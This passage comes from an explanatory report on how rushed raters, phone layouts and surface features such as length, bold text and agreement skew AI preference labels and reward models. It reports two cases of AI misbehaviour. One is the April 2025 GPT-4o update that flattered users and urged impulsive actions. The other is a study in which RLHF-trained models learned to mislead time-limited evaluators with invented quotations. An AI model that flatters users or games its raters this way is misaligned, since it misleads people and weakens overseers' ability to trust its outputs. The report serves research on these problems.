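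Layout probably explains some of the disagreement between studies about how device affects identical answers. In Décieux and Sischka's survey, computer users saw lists as a grid, which makes it easy to choose the same column for every item. Phone users saw one item at a time and gave more varied answers. Soszynski's phone users had to open a menu for each item, and they repeated answers about as often as computer users. But the Czech survey was also fully adapted to phones, and identical answers were more common on phones there, the only robust and sizeable device effect in that study.

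Wenz's work shows how fragile such results can be. In his working paper of April 2017, people with small phones were significantly more likely to give the same answer throughout a grid, but the result depended on 4 people out of 71. The effect was no longer significant in the revised analysis in his thesis, *Sources of error in mobile survey data collection* (December 2017). Instead, people with small phones ticked significantly fewer options in questions that allowed several, which they hadn't done in the April analysis.

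#### Order and position

Order effects are especially relevant to comparisons of AI answers, because one answer has to come first. Mavletova expected phone users to favour options at the top of a list, because a small screen hides the rest until people scroll. To test this, she reversed the order of the options for half of her respondents on six questions.

The order effect differed significantly between devices on only one question, which asked how long people had been using the internet on their phones. Computer users favoured the top of the list. In Mavletova's model, 7.0% of them chose "less than 3 months" when it came first and 4.0% when it came last. The order made no difference among phone users. Mavletova suggests that scrolling may have helped, since phone users had to pass every option to reach the next page.

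Revilla and colleagues, however, found that when questions asked people to rank options by clicking on them, people favored early options more if the layout was adapted to the phone screen than if it wasn't. The adapted layout stacked the options in a longer vertical list to avoid sideways scrolling, and this convenience apparently made the answers slightly worse.

#### Attention and first impressions

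Revilla and colleagues found that people passed attention checks almost equally often on computers and on well-designed phone pages. In the first round, 89.0% of people on computers followed the instruction, compared with 88.8% of phone users with an adapted layout and 81.6% of those with an unadapted one. With about 600 people on each version, a true gap of more than about four percentage points between computers and adapted phones is unlikely. However, the adapted version displayed the instruction by itself, while the other two put it inside a grid, so phone users with the adapted layout may have had an easier check to pass.

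Esch and colleagues also found a possible weakness that attention checks missed. They used the cognitive reflection test, in which the answer that first springs to mind is wrong. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. In 2021, people on mobile devices did worse than computer users on three of the four platforms that had enough mobile users to compare. In 2024, with different questions, mobile users again scored slightly lower on average. On the survey platform Prolific, for example, they averaged 2.08 out of 3, against 2.26 for computer users.

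This is more worrying for AI ratings than a few extra identical answers in a grid, because choosing between two fluent answers about painkillers also requires people to look past a first impression. However, the people in Esch and colleagues' study chose their own devices, so those on phones may have been less practised at this sort of puzzle. Antoun and colleagues included the test in their crossover experiment, where the same people used both devices, and concluded that answers were at least as thoughtful on phones. Their design isolates a device effect much better, so differences between people are probably the better explanation for Esch and colleagues' result.

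More recent work hasn't settled the remaining disagreements. People chose their own devices in both the Soszynski study and the one by Esch and colleagues, and there doesn't seem to be a 2025 or 2026 meta-analysis of the results.

### Noise, company and other tasks

Phones might also affect answers indirectly, because people use them in distracting places. In the crossover experiments, people could answer wherever they liked, so the comparison between devices already included some of this indirect effect. Antoun and colleagues found that people were more likely to multitask and to have others around them when they used a phone, but that neither affected the quality of their answers much.

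Phone users' surroundings are also less chaotic than the bus example suggests. In Revilla and colleagues' first round, 77% of phone users answered from home. Other people were present for 27.0% of phone users and 19.8% of computer users, and the gap widened in the second round, to 29.4% and 16.8%. In Mavletova's Russian study, almost 20% of phone users answered while travelling or in a café, bar or restaurant. Only 3% of computer users answered from somewhere other than home or the office.

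Distraction is common on every device. Wenz cites a study of American political surveys in which 22% to 37% of people taking a ten-minute survey said they had also been doing something else. In surveys of about half an hour, around half said so. The most common distractions were television, conversations and phone calls.

Phone users appear less distracted than computer users when software records what they do on the device. Décieux and Sischka counted how often people left the survey window for at least 30 seconds. After weighting, the average was about 0.41 times for computer users and about 0.18 times for phone users. The researchers suggest that phone users may overestimate their multitasking when asked about it afterwards. Another explanation is that self-reports and software capture different kinds of distraction. Software would count checking email in another window, which is easy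 on a computer, but on both computers and phones it misses distractions away from the screen.

People who say they were multitasking mostly give answers of similar quality to everyone else's. Wenz points out that this could be because people multitask only when they can cope with it, and turn off the television, for example, if it makes reading hard. To find out how distraction affects people who haven't chosen it, researchers have to impose it.

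#### Wenz's distraction experiment

Wenz ran an experiment in a laboratory at the University of Essex with 261 students aged 18 to 25, whom he paid £6 each. He randomly assigned them to a desktop computer or an iPad, and to one of three conditions. Some worked in quiet. Others listened through headphones to pop music and a presenter from BBC Radio 1. The rest worked while four people, on Wenz's instructions, loudly played a word-guessing game at a table in the middle of the room. Everyone filled in the same questionnaire, which typically took about 15 minutes.

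In the quiet condition, at most 5% of students on either device said they felt very or extremely distracted, compared with between 24% and 36% with music or loud company. Yet Wenz found no statistically significant difference on any of his ten measures of data quality, which included identical answers in grids, agreement, "don't know" answers and the length of typed replies. Distracted students didn't take longer either.

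Distraction could still be harmful, because the two measures that tested attention and careful thinking most directly both got worse. Distracted students failed a reading check 40% of the time, compared with 31% in the quiet condition, and they got an average of 2.35 of the three cognitive reflection questions wrong, compared with 2.11. The second difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. With groups of this size, the reading check result is compatible with anything from about 3 percentage points fewer failures under distraction to about 21 points more. An effect near the top of that range would matter a good deal to anyone collecting preference labels.

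The experiment also didn't include phones, because the laboratory could only provide tablets. The students sat at a desk and used an iPad with a 9.7-inch screen, which has far more room for text than a phone. They were young and probably used to working with music on.

Perhaps most importantly, the students could ignore the noise. Wenz explains that distractions should do the most harm when they compete for the same mental resources as the task. Eating while filling in a survey causes little trouble, but writing a social media post could cause a lot. The person on the bus has to keep checking where the bus is, which is closer to a second task than to background music. Wenz proposes repeating the study outside the laboratory, for instance in a quiet library and on a busy street. The results would be a better guide to how people rate answers on their phones.

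There is also some evidence that distraction matters outside the laboratory. Esch and colleagues combined several measures of attentiveness into one score and found that mobile and computer users had comparable scores. Scores varied, however, with distractions in people's surroundings, what they had been doing beforehand and their reasons for taking part. These are correlations, since nobody assigned people to distracting places, but they fit the idea that circumstances matter more than the device.

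### Why AI ratings may be different

Nobody seems to have published a study that splits AI preference labels by device, so any view about phone ratings has to be based partly on surveys. Surveys are a better comparison for some ratings than for others.

Rating AI answers on a phone works fairly well when the answers are short. Antoun and colleagues found that people on phones had trouble moving small sliders and date wheels to the right place, but an in-app comparison needs only a tap. Comparing two answers of a couple of sentences each isn't much harder than answering a survey question, and the survey evidence gives little reason to expect phone users to do it worse.

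Comparing long answers on a phone takes more scrolling than answering a survey question, which is usually a sentence or two followed by a short list of options. Two 350-word answers fill about seven phone screens if a screen holds 100 words. The maximum dose in the second painkiller answer could be three or four screens below the maximum dose in the first, so a phone user would have to remember one while looking for the other, or keep scrolling back and forth. A computer can show much more of both answers at once. Antoun and colleagues concluded that people can answer well on phones if the format is easy to use on a small touchscreen, but a seven-screen comparison probably isn't.

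Few survey items require this much reading. The closest example in these studies is probably the reading check in Wenz's experiment. It looked like a question about how people were feeling, but a sentence within a long paragraph of instructions told them to ignore that question and tick "none of the above". Nearly a third of the students in the quiet condition missed that instruction, although they were in a laboratory with nothing else to do. People evidently skip long passages even in good conditions, and they are unlikely to read more carefully on a small screen on a bus.

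The lack of a stronger order effect on phones may not carry over to preference ratings either. If Mavletova is right that scrolling made her phone users look at every option, that safeguard is missing from an app that lets someone choose the first answer without reaching the end of the second. Hurried phone users could then favour the first answer, even though survey respondents on phones mostly don't.

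Phones also make accidental responses more likely, at least when pages load slowly. More than half of Mavletova's phone users skipped a question about their income, while none of her computer users did. She thinks most of those who skipped it never saw it, because they had pressed "next" several times while waiting for the page. When someone is comparing AI responses, a stray tap like this could create a preference label instead of a blank.

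#### Hurry and the option of quitting

The survey evidence also comes mostly from people who weren't in much of a hurry. In recent studies, phone users took about as long as computer users, or slightly longer. Households in Soszynski's survey about an energy rebate averaged 5 minutes 32 seconds on phones and 5 minutes 45 seconds on computers. People with that much time to spare are in a very different position from someone about to get off a bus or train.

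People who are really in a hurry can quit a survey, and more of them do on phones. This probably helps keep the remaining answers good. In an in-app comparison with no obvious way to skip, someone who would have quit a survey gives a preference label instead.

A rough calculation suggests that this could make only a small difference to label accuracy. Suppose that attentive people pick the better answer 80% of the time, and people who just want to get past the question pick it 50% of the time. Suppose also that the second group makes up 13% of raters on phones and 5% on computers, which are the shares of people who quit surveys in the review that Clement and colleagues cite. Phone labels would then be right about 76% of the time, and computer labels 78.5%.

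But those quitting rates come from people who had agreed to do a survey. Pollfish, one of the platforms in Esch and colleagues' study, shows questionnaires inside other companies' apps, which is closer to what happens to a ChatGPT user. Judging by Pollfish's reported completion rate, 74% of the people who started the 2024 questionnaire didn't finish it, compared with about 2% on Prolific. If 74% of people tapped at random, only about 58% of labels would favour the better answer. That is surely too pessimistic for a single question, since many people who won't finish a questionnaire will still read two short answers. But it suggests that interrupting people could do far more damage to the labels than having them answer on a phone.

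In another comparison from the same study, Esch and colleagues used Pollfish twice in 2021, once through its own system, which filters out suspect responses, and once through a channel without that filter. About 71% of respondents in each sample used mobile devices. With the filter, hardly anyone failed two or more of the three attention checks. Without it, between a fifth and a quarter of respondents did, but failure rates did not differ significantly between mobile and computer users. If AI ratings follow the same pattern, a company that discarded every label from a phone would lose many careful judgments and still keep many careless ones from computer users.

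## Which surface features hurried raters reward

People who choose between AI answers tend to pick the longer one, the one with more bold text, and the one that agrees with them. Several large datasets show these preferences, and some of the preferences persist when the answers are similarly accurate. But nobody seems to have shown that the preferences are stronger in hurried people than in careful people, so the link with hurry is still an inference.

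### Scale AI's in-app comparisons

The published data closest to the choice on the bus come from Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Scale, which sells training data to AI developers, runs a chat app where registered users can talk to models from several companies. The app occasionally interrupts to ask the user to compare two unlabeled answers, one from the model they have been talking to and one from a rival. Users can choose the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The app then names the models, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the winner.

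Users can skip a comparison before they see either answer, so the people in the greatest hurry probably drop out. Users also have a reason to choose well, because the conversation continues from the answer they pick. Both should make these votes somewhat more careful than a quick rating tapped on a phone during a bus ride.

Most of the voters are casual users. About 60% had made three or fewer comparisons, and people with fewer than 20 supplied 95.3% of all comparisons. With so few votes per person, it would be hard to tell who is careless. The voters also aren't representative of the public. Their median age is 31, and nearly 89% have at least some college education, which Scale worked out from their résumés.

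Longer answers won much more often. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. A token is a chunk of text averaging about three quarters of an English word, so 2,000 tokens is about 1,500 words, or 15 phone screens at 100 words a screen. These are raw figures, and part of the gap could reflect quality, because models that write more may also be better.

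#### Style control

To separate style from quality, Scale adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model. This method is called style control, and LMSYS (2024), the research group behind Chatbot Arena, used it earlier for that site's ranking. Scale's version looks roughly like this:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the models that wrote the two answers. Each d is the difference between the answers in one style feature, and each γ is the weight of that feature. Scale uses length, loading time and the amount of Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold text. Scale also adjusts for any advantage the user's current model may have. A regression finds the strengths and weights that best fit all the votes.

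Suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's answer is longer by enough to add 0.4 to its log-odds of winning. A then wins with probability σ(0.4), or about 60%. Without the length term, the regression would fit those extra wins by giving A a higher strength.

The result depends partly on how researchers measure the features. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of both answers, because 20 extra tokens matter more to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. Answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens give 0.02. Scale uses the plain difference in tokens, which is 20 in both cases.

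With all three style controls, Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth in Scale's ranking, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3, which often answered without Markdown, rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled for Markdown alone.

#### A preference for slower answers

Surprisingly, the regression also showed that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Users see both answers on the screen at once, so they can tell which is slower. Scale suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but says that an unmeasured factor could be responsible.

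One possible explanation is the difficulty of the question. Scale compared Claude models with and without extended thinking, a setting that makes them reason longer before they answer. The thinking versions did better on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easier ones. If a model takes longest on the questions where extra thought helps most, its slow answers will tend to be good, and the model's average strength won't account for that.

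Whatever its cause, this result is evidence against the idea that many hurried users tap whichever answer finishes first. If they did, faster answers would tend to win.

### Length compared with accuracy

Scale's version of style control adjusts for a model's average quality, but each model's answers vary in quality, and its better answers may also be its longer ones. To address this, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had another AI model score the factual accuracy of every answer from 0 to 10. From 128,317 English-language comparisons that visitors to Arena, the public voting site, made in mid-2024 and mid-2025, they estimated how a user with average tastes would choose between two answers that differ in only one respect.

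| How the first answer differs from the second | How often the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Scores 7 for accuracy, not 3 | 73% |
| Is one standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Scores 10 for accuracy, not 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | 54% |
| Contains emoji | about 52% |
| Appears on the right | about 50.5% |
| Uses tentative wording | about 47.5% |

(The percentages for emoji, position and tentative wording are conversions of the study's coefficients.)

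Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, an answer one standard deviation longer than another is roughly three times as long. Tripling an answer's length therefore helps slightly more than raising its accuracy from 7 to 10, but much less than raising its accuracy from 3 to 7. Voters seem to notice serious errors, at least on average.

Errors in the accuracy scores probably make accuracy look less important than it is. When Fradkin and colleagues had a second AI model score a sample of answers, the two models put an estimated 81% of them in the same broad accuracy band (low, middling or high).

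An older analysis of Arena votes also suggests that people overlook small mistakes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had GPT-4-Turbo label about 5,200 pairs of answers for 29 properties, including errors of different severity. Other things being equal, the answer with fewer severe errors won about 63% of the time. The answer with fewer moderate errors won only 52% of the time, and having fewer minor errors gave no advantage (49%). A wrong maximum dose for a painkiller would surely count as severe, but voters can penalise it only if they notice it.

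In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) held substance constant in another way, by comparing answers to the same prompt and adjusting for the model, the position on the screen and other features of the text. They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 crowdworkers held conversations with AI models. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. An answer one standard deviation longer got 5.56 more points, the largest effect of the 12 features examined. Relevance to the prompt came second, with 3.69 points.

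Later in the conversations, participants rated pairs of answers from the same model. The effect of length was smaller in these pairs, at 1.84 points, but still the largest. Comparing answers from the same model removes many differences in quality that a statistical adjustment can miss, so the lower figure may be closer to the effect of length itself. Even so, the longer answer in a pair could also be the more complete one.

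### Bold text and headings

The effect of formatting is harder to measure than that of length because the two usually come together. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like Arena. After adjusting for which models wrote the answers and for headings, lists, emoji and code blocks, they found that answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. In an otherwise even contest, that means a win about 54% of the time. Headings added 9% to the odds and lists about 7%.

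When the researchers also adjusted for length and several features of the language, the figure for bold text fell to 11%. Longer answers contain more bold text, so some of the apparent preference for bold was probably a preference for length or something else that long answers offer. Length added about 8% to the odds in this analysis.

Length plays a much larger role in Arena's own figures. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from Arena (also called LMArena), reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length, compared with 0.029 for headings and 0.014 for bold text. The two sites have different voters and languages, and the analyses measure and adjust for different things. It seems safe to say that long, well-formatted answers win more often, but not how much each feature contributes.

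Tastes in formatting also vary widely. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 42% of users prefer an answer without a table and 46% dislike emoji, although on average users slightly favor both. Users agree much more about length, with only 9% preferring shorter answers on a typical prompt.

Zilinskas and colleagues also analyzed topics separately and found that bold text was associated with 36% higher odds of winning on health questions, compared with 22% across all topics in the same kind of analysis. That would be worrying for ratings made on phones, where health is the most common subject, but the estimates for smaller topics have wide margins of error, and the order of those topics could easily change with more data.

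### Position on the screen

Voters on public sites hardly favour either side of the screen, although someone who taps the first acceptable answer should. Fradkin and colleagues found that the answer on the right had an advantage of about half a percentage point. If all of that came from people who tap the right-hand answer without reading, they would cast only about 1% of votes. The true share could be higher if other people also tap the left-hand answer without reading, since the two habits would offset each other.

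In the Compar:IA data, the answer labelled A won 49.94% of decisive votes. Zilinskas and colleagues note that this fits the balanced way the dataset was built, so it may be weaker evidence of where people tap.

Arena's results, like the survey results on order, may not carry over to in-app comparisons on phones, because Arena visitors can leave without voting and a small screen makes the second answer easier to miss.

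### Confidence, warnings and refusals

Raters seem to prefer answers that sound confident, but the effect is small when accuracy is held constant. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that tentative wording lowers an answer's chance of winning by only about two and a half percentage points. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and others in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. That is a more serious problem because it means a confident tone can hide mistakes.

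Raters react more strongly when an assistant says it can't help than when it adds ordinary words of caution. In the PRISM ratings, each standard deviation increase in language typical of refusals, including reminders that the writer is only an AI, lowered an answer's score by 2.14 points, while words of caution had almost no effect. Li and colleagues found that voters clearly disliked answers in which the model admitted its limits, particularly in conversation and in response to unsafe requests.

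For the painkiller question, this is fairly reassuring about an answer that warns about kidney disease, but less so about one that says the assistant can't judge the risk without knowing what else the person takes, even though that may be the more honest answer.

A positive tone also helps a little. When Arena left formatting out of its analysis, a positive tone still attracted votes, while neutral and negative tones lost them. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that, with accuracy and other features held constant, a positive tone adds only about one percentage point.

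### Agreement with the user

A rater has to read at least the opening of an answer to know whether it agrees with them, so agreement isn't quite a surface feature. But a hurried rater may read only the opening. Li and colleagues examined 388 comparisons in which the user's message expressed a personal view. Out of 29 properties, voters valued support for that view the most, ahead of rich information and good formatting. Voters also gave answers little credit for correcting mistakes or biases in a question.

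Li and colleagues could adjust for errors and the other properties they had labelled, but agreement with the user is hard to separate from substance because a good answer will often support a user's reasonable opinion.

#### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of an assistant that agreed too readily is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. On Sunday the company changed the model's system prompt in response to the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI.

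OpenAI believes that adding thumbs ratings to the reward helped weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). It acknowledges that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers. Adding the ratings had seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' approval. Trials of this kind rely partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices. OpenAI was therefore checking the model with the same kind of quick user reactions it had partly trained it on, and a fault that users enjoy can get through both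 training and testing.

OpenAI's account does not attribute the failure to phones or haste. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have contributed. The episode shows that user approval can be a poor guide to good behaviour, but it is not evidence that the users who approved were hurried.

### Whether hurry makes these cues matter more

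People can prefer longer answers without being in a hurry, since even those who read everything may like more detail. Participants in PRISM gave longer answers higher scores, although the median answer was only 57 words, which takes about 15 seconds to read.

Hurry might still make raters like longer responses more, perhaps because they rely on length as a sign of quality. Or they might like length as much as before but stop checking accuracy, so that length decides more of their choices.

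Fradkin and colleagues' estimates illustrate how much preferences could shift if users merely stopped checking accuracy. Suppose a short answer has a perfect accuracy score, while its rival scores 3 but is one standard deviation longer. By their estimates, the short answer gains 1.3 from its accuracy and loses 0.39 from its length, so an average user picks it with probability σ(1.3 − 0.39), or about 71%. A user who likes length just as much but gives no weight to accuracy picks it with probability σ(−0.39), or about 40%. The longer, less accurate answer's win rate rises from 29% to 60% without any change in how much users like length.

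In the same estimates, 16% of users give no weight to accuracy. Some of them may not have checked the answers, but others may have been unable to tell which one was right. Some of the AI judge's scores are also wrong, which could affect the figure. The 16% also depends on the researchers' assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. Because the analysis treats every vote separately, it can't distinguish people who never check from people who check only sometimes.

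#### Longer conversations in the French data

The most suggestive evidence on attention comes from Compar:IA, where people can vote after one exchange or continue the conversation first. Bold text was associated with 30% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 7% when they voted after several. Adjusting for length and language reduced these figures to about 16% and 3%, and the gap was still statistically significant. The advantage of longer answers was also smaller when people voted after several exchanges, at about 8% compared with 11% after one, but that difference could be due to chance.

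One explanation is that people who have seen more of a model's work rely less on how it looks. Varied vocabulary, which people notice only by reading, helped answers about equally in both groups. This is consistent with that explanation, and it suggests that people who voted after a single exchange read at least some of the text.

Zilinskas and colleagues warn against treating the number of exchanges as a measure of attention. Someone may read a single answer carefully or skim through five. People also choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or be responding to the quality of the first answers. The researchers suggest an experiment that adds or removes formatting at random and, with people's consent, records their scrolling and reading time.

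#### Judging under a time limit

Several experiments have come closer to answering the question, but none settles it. In the best known, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 experienced readers to judge an AI model's answers to questions about long passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, but the readers had three minutes. They had a good reason to try to be accurate, because they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

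The evaluators saw answers from a model before and after this kind of training, without knowing which was which. Training didn't make the model noticeably more accurate, but it made its mistakes more convincing. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model built for the task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one built on Arena votes. In a separate test, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

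The evaluators' overall error rate on the passages reached 58.5% with the task-specific reward model. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would have produced errors about half the time. A shortage of time alone should push people towards guessing, so the model's arguments, which included invented quotations and statistics, apparently led many evaluators to the wrong answer.

But Wen and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit for a given task, and the evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The experiment compares two versions of a model, not hurried and unhurried people, so it can't show whether evaluators would have done better with ten minutes or worse with thirty seconds.

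Later work also cast doubt on the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the text. The reward model didn't receive the passage, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

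When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the missing text and made other changes, including switching to a newer base model, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to about 72%. The misleading behaviour they had reproduced in simulation disappeared. But they reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the tests with people.

Another version of their critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team says it deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. On that reading, the experiment reasonably simulates an extremely hurried judge and shows that a model trained to satisfy one can learn to sound right without being right. However, the researchers assumed this hurry and did not measure it in people.

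*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) varied the length of AI answers to critical-thinking questions and asked people whether each answer was correct. Participants generally accepted the AI's suggestions. Longer answers took longer to read, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of length from that of reading time or tiredness. They recommend that future studies limit people's time or record how long they spend on each answer.

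No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether giving raters of AI answers less time makes length or formatting sway them more. The persuasion experiments on the number of arguments are only a partial substitute because they varied how much people cared, not how much time they had.

A fairly easy experiment could test whether hurry makes raters like length more or only stops them checking answers. Researchers could randomly give some raters ten seconds and others as long as they like, and show everyone two kinds of comparison. In one, both answers would be correct but one would be padded. In the other, the longer answer would give a wrong dose. If hurry makes raters like length more, the padded answer should win more often in the hurried group. If hurry only stops them checking, the padded answer should do no better in the hurried group than in the unhurried one, but the answer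 with the wrong dose should win more often.

### When length and formatting are real merits

Length and formatting often help the reader, so it may be unfair to call these preferences biases. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they had learned. Those studies used teaching materials, but the benefit could easily carry over to chatbot answers. Someone on a bus with ten seconds to spare might be helped most by an answer that puts the maximum dose of a medicine in bold.

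A comparison by Zilinskas and colleagues gives no support to the idea that style control, which removes the influence of formatting from a ranking, reveals a model's true quality. If formatting mostly fooled people, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of ability that involve no voting. Agreement was slightly lower on all seven tests they used, although none of the differences was statistically clear. On the broadest test, which covered 38 models, the correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.703. The tests mostly cover subjects such as science, mathematics and programming, so they may be a poor guide to what makes a good answer about painkillers.

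Length also seems to matter most among short answers, where extra text is most likely to add something. In the Compar:IA data, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. We would expect this if voters want complete answers, since a second paragraph usually adds more than a tenth paragraph does. But voters who only glance at the two answers might show the same pattern, because 200 extra words are much more obvious beside a short answer than beside a long one.

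In PRISM, 24% of participants explicitly asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% asked for shorter ones. The software that counted these requests misses most of them, so both true figures are probably higher. People who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their later ratings, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect what people want. However, PRISM's answers were very short by current standards. The median answer in the Compar:IA data is 691 tokens, or perhaps 500 words, and someone who wanted more than PRISM's 57 words may not want more than 500.

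A hurried person on a phone might choose the longer answer because it looks more thorough, or the shorter one because it takes less scrolling. None of these analyses separates phones from computers, so it's unclear which tendency is stronger, or whether the 9% who prefer shorter answers are mostly on phones. If they are, phone votes could weaken the general preference for length.

The right length can also depend on the setting, since the person on the bus may want two sentences about painkillers now and the full explanation at home that evening.

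## How careless labels change what a reward model learns

Hurried raters who tap at random shrink the differences between a reward model's scores but leave the better answers ahead. If raters instead go by a surface cue such as length, the model can score worse answers higher, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't fix that.

### Two kinds of careless label

Suppose one of two answers about painkillers is slightly better and also shorter, and attentive raters pick it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this implies a score gap of about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is 0.60.

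Suppose also that a share λ of the labels comes from people who tap at random. They pick each answer half the time, so the better answer wins with probability

P = (1 − λ)σ(Δr) + λ/2

Here Δr is the score gap that fits the attentive raters' choices. If attentive raters pick the better answer 60% of the time and 40% of all labels are random, the better answer wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56% of the time. A reward model that fits this figure gives the better answer a lead of 0.24 instead of 0.41. Larger leads shrink proportionally more. If attentive raters picked the better answer 95% of the time, its lead would fall from 2.94 to 1.21. But the better answer still wins more than half the time as long as some raters are paying attention, so it keeps the higher score.

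Now suppose the careless raters go by length. The formula becomes

P = (1 − λ)σ(Δr) + λσ(cΔs)

where Δs is the difference between the two answers on the surface cue and c is how strongly careless raters follow it. The better answer is the shorter one, so Δs is negative, and we can say that careless raters pick it only 30% of the time. If they supply 40% of the labels, the better answer wins 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 48% of the time, and the reward model gives the worse answer the higher score. The order reverses once more than a third of the labels are cue-driven, because 2/3 × 0.6 + 1/3 × 0.3 is exactly 50%.

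Choosing by length can also make labels more accurate. If the better answer were the longer one, the same careless raters would pick it 70% of the time, and it would win 64% of comparisons overall, more than it would with attentive raters alone. Length and formatting are often real merits, so many labels based on them will be correct. The harm comes from pairs where length or formatting favors the worse answer.

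### More labels and majority votes

Collecting more labels is a good way to offset random error. If raters pick the better answer 56% of the time instead of 60%, a company needs nearly three times as many labels to be equally sure which answer is better, which is expensive but possible.

When raters' errors follow a cue, collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the wrong figure more precise. With 100 labels, the company couldn't tell whether raters choose an answer 48% or 52% of the time. With 100,000, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, and the company would be almost certain that the worse answer is better.

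Asking several people to judge the same pair and taking the majority has the same limitation. The table shows how often the majority picks the better answer in this example, if each rater independently has a 40% chance of being careless.

| Raters per pair | All attentive | 40% random | 40% cue-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 61% | 46% |
| 101 | 98% | 89% | 34% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 10% |

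In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) reach the same conclusion about a different cause. They suggest that paid raters under prolonged stress may start to prefer different answers, such as very comforting ones. In their formula, the average label shifts by the share of labels given in the altered state, multiplied by how far that state moves raters' choices. In the painkiller example, that is 40% of a 30-point drop, or 12 points.

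Averaging doesn't remove the shift, even if the raters are independent. If raters also share working conditions, their labels carry less independent information. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. These figures are invented, and the paper contains no data from raters. Phone users share an app, though not an employer, and a layout that hides half of the second answer could push many of their ratings in the same direction.

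Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that no number of votes can distinguish raters who are all equally biased towards longer answers from unbiased raters who think length makes an answer better. Votes can show how biased one rater is compared with another, if the company knows who cast each vote and enough raters judged the same pairs. This is mildly encouraging, since hurried and careful raters presumably differ in how biased they are. To find out how biased everyone is, the company needs outside information, such as a few judgments from people it knows to be unbiased.

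### Why close calls suffer most

The share of cue-driven labels that it takes to reverse an order depends on how clear the difference is. If attentive raters pick the better answer with probability p and careless ones with probability q, the reversal comes at

λ = (p − 0.5) / (p − q)

With q still at 30%, careless raters would have to supply two thirds of the labels to overturn a 90% preference, a third to overturn a 60% preference, and only about 5% to overturn a 51% preference. Hurried taps are probably a small share of most companies' labels, so they are unlikely to make a reward model score gibberish above a good answer, but they could easily determine which answer it scores higher when the preference is close.

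The difference between two answers can be important even when raters are closely divided. If two fluent answers differ only in the maximum dose they give, the votes could split almost evenly, and a few raters who judge by length could determine which dose the reward model scores higher.

### How much random error training tolerates

Researchers have tested the effects of careless labels by corrupting labels on purpose. Some reverse a share of the labels, while others replace a share with random ones, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Someone who taps at random still picks the right answer half the time, so making 40% of labels random reverses only about 20% of them. Reversing 50% of labels at random leaves no information.

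The best-known early study is Gao, Alon and Metzler's *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024). They trained a language model to summarise Reddit posts and reply in conversations, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the language model instead of training a separate reward model. A larger model supplied the "true" preferences, and the researchers made between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They then measured how often the larger model preferred the language model's answers after DPO to its answers before.

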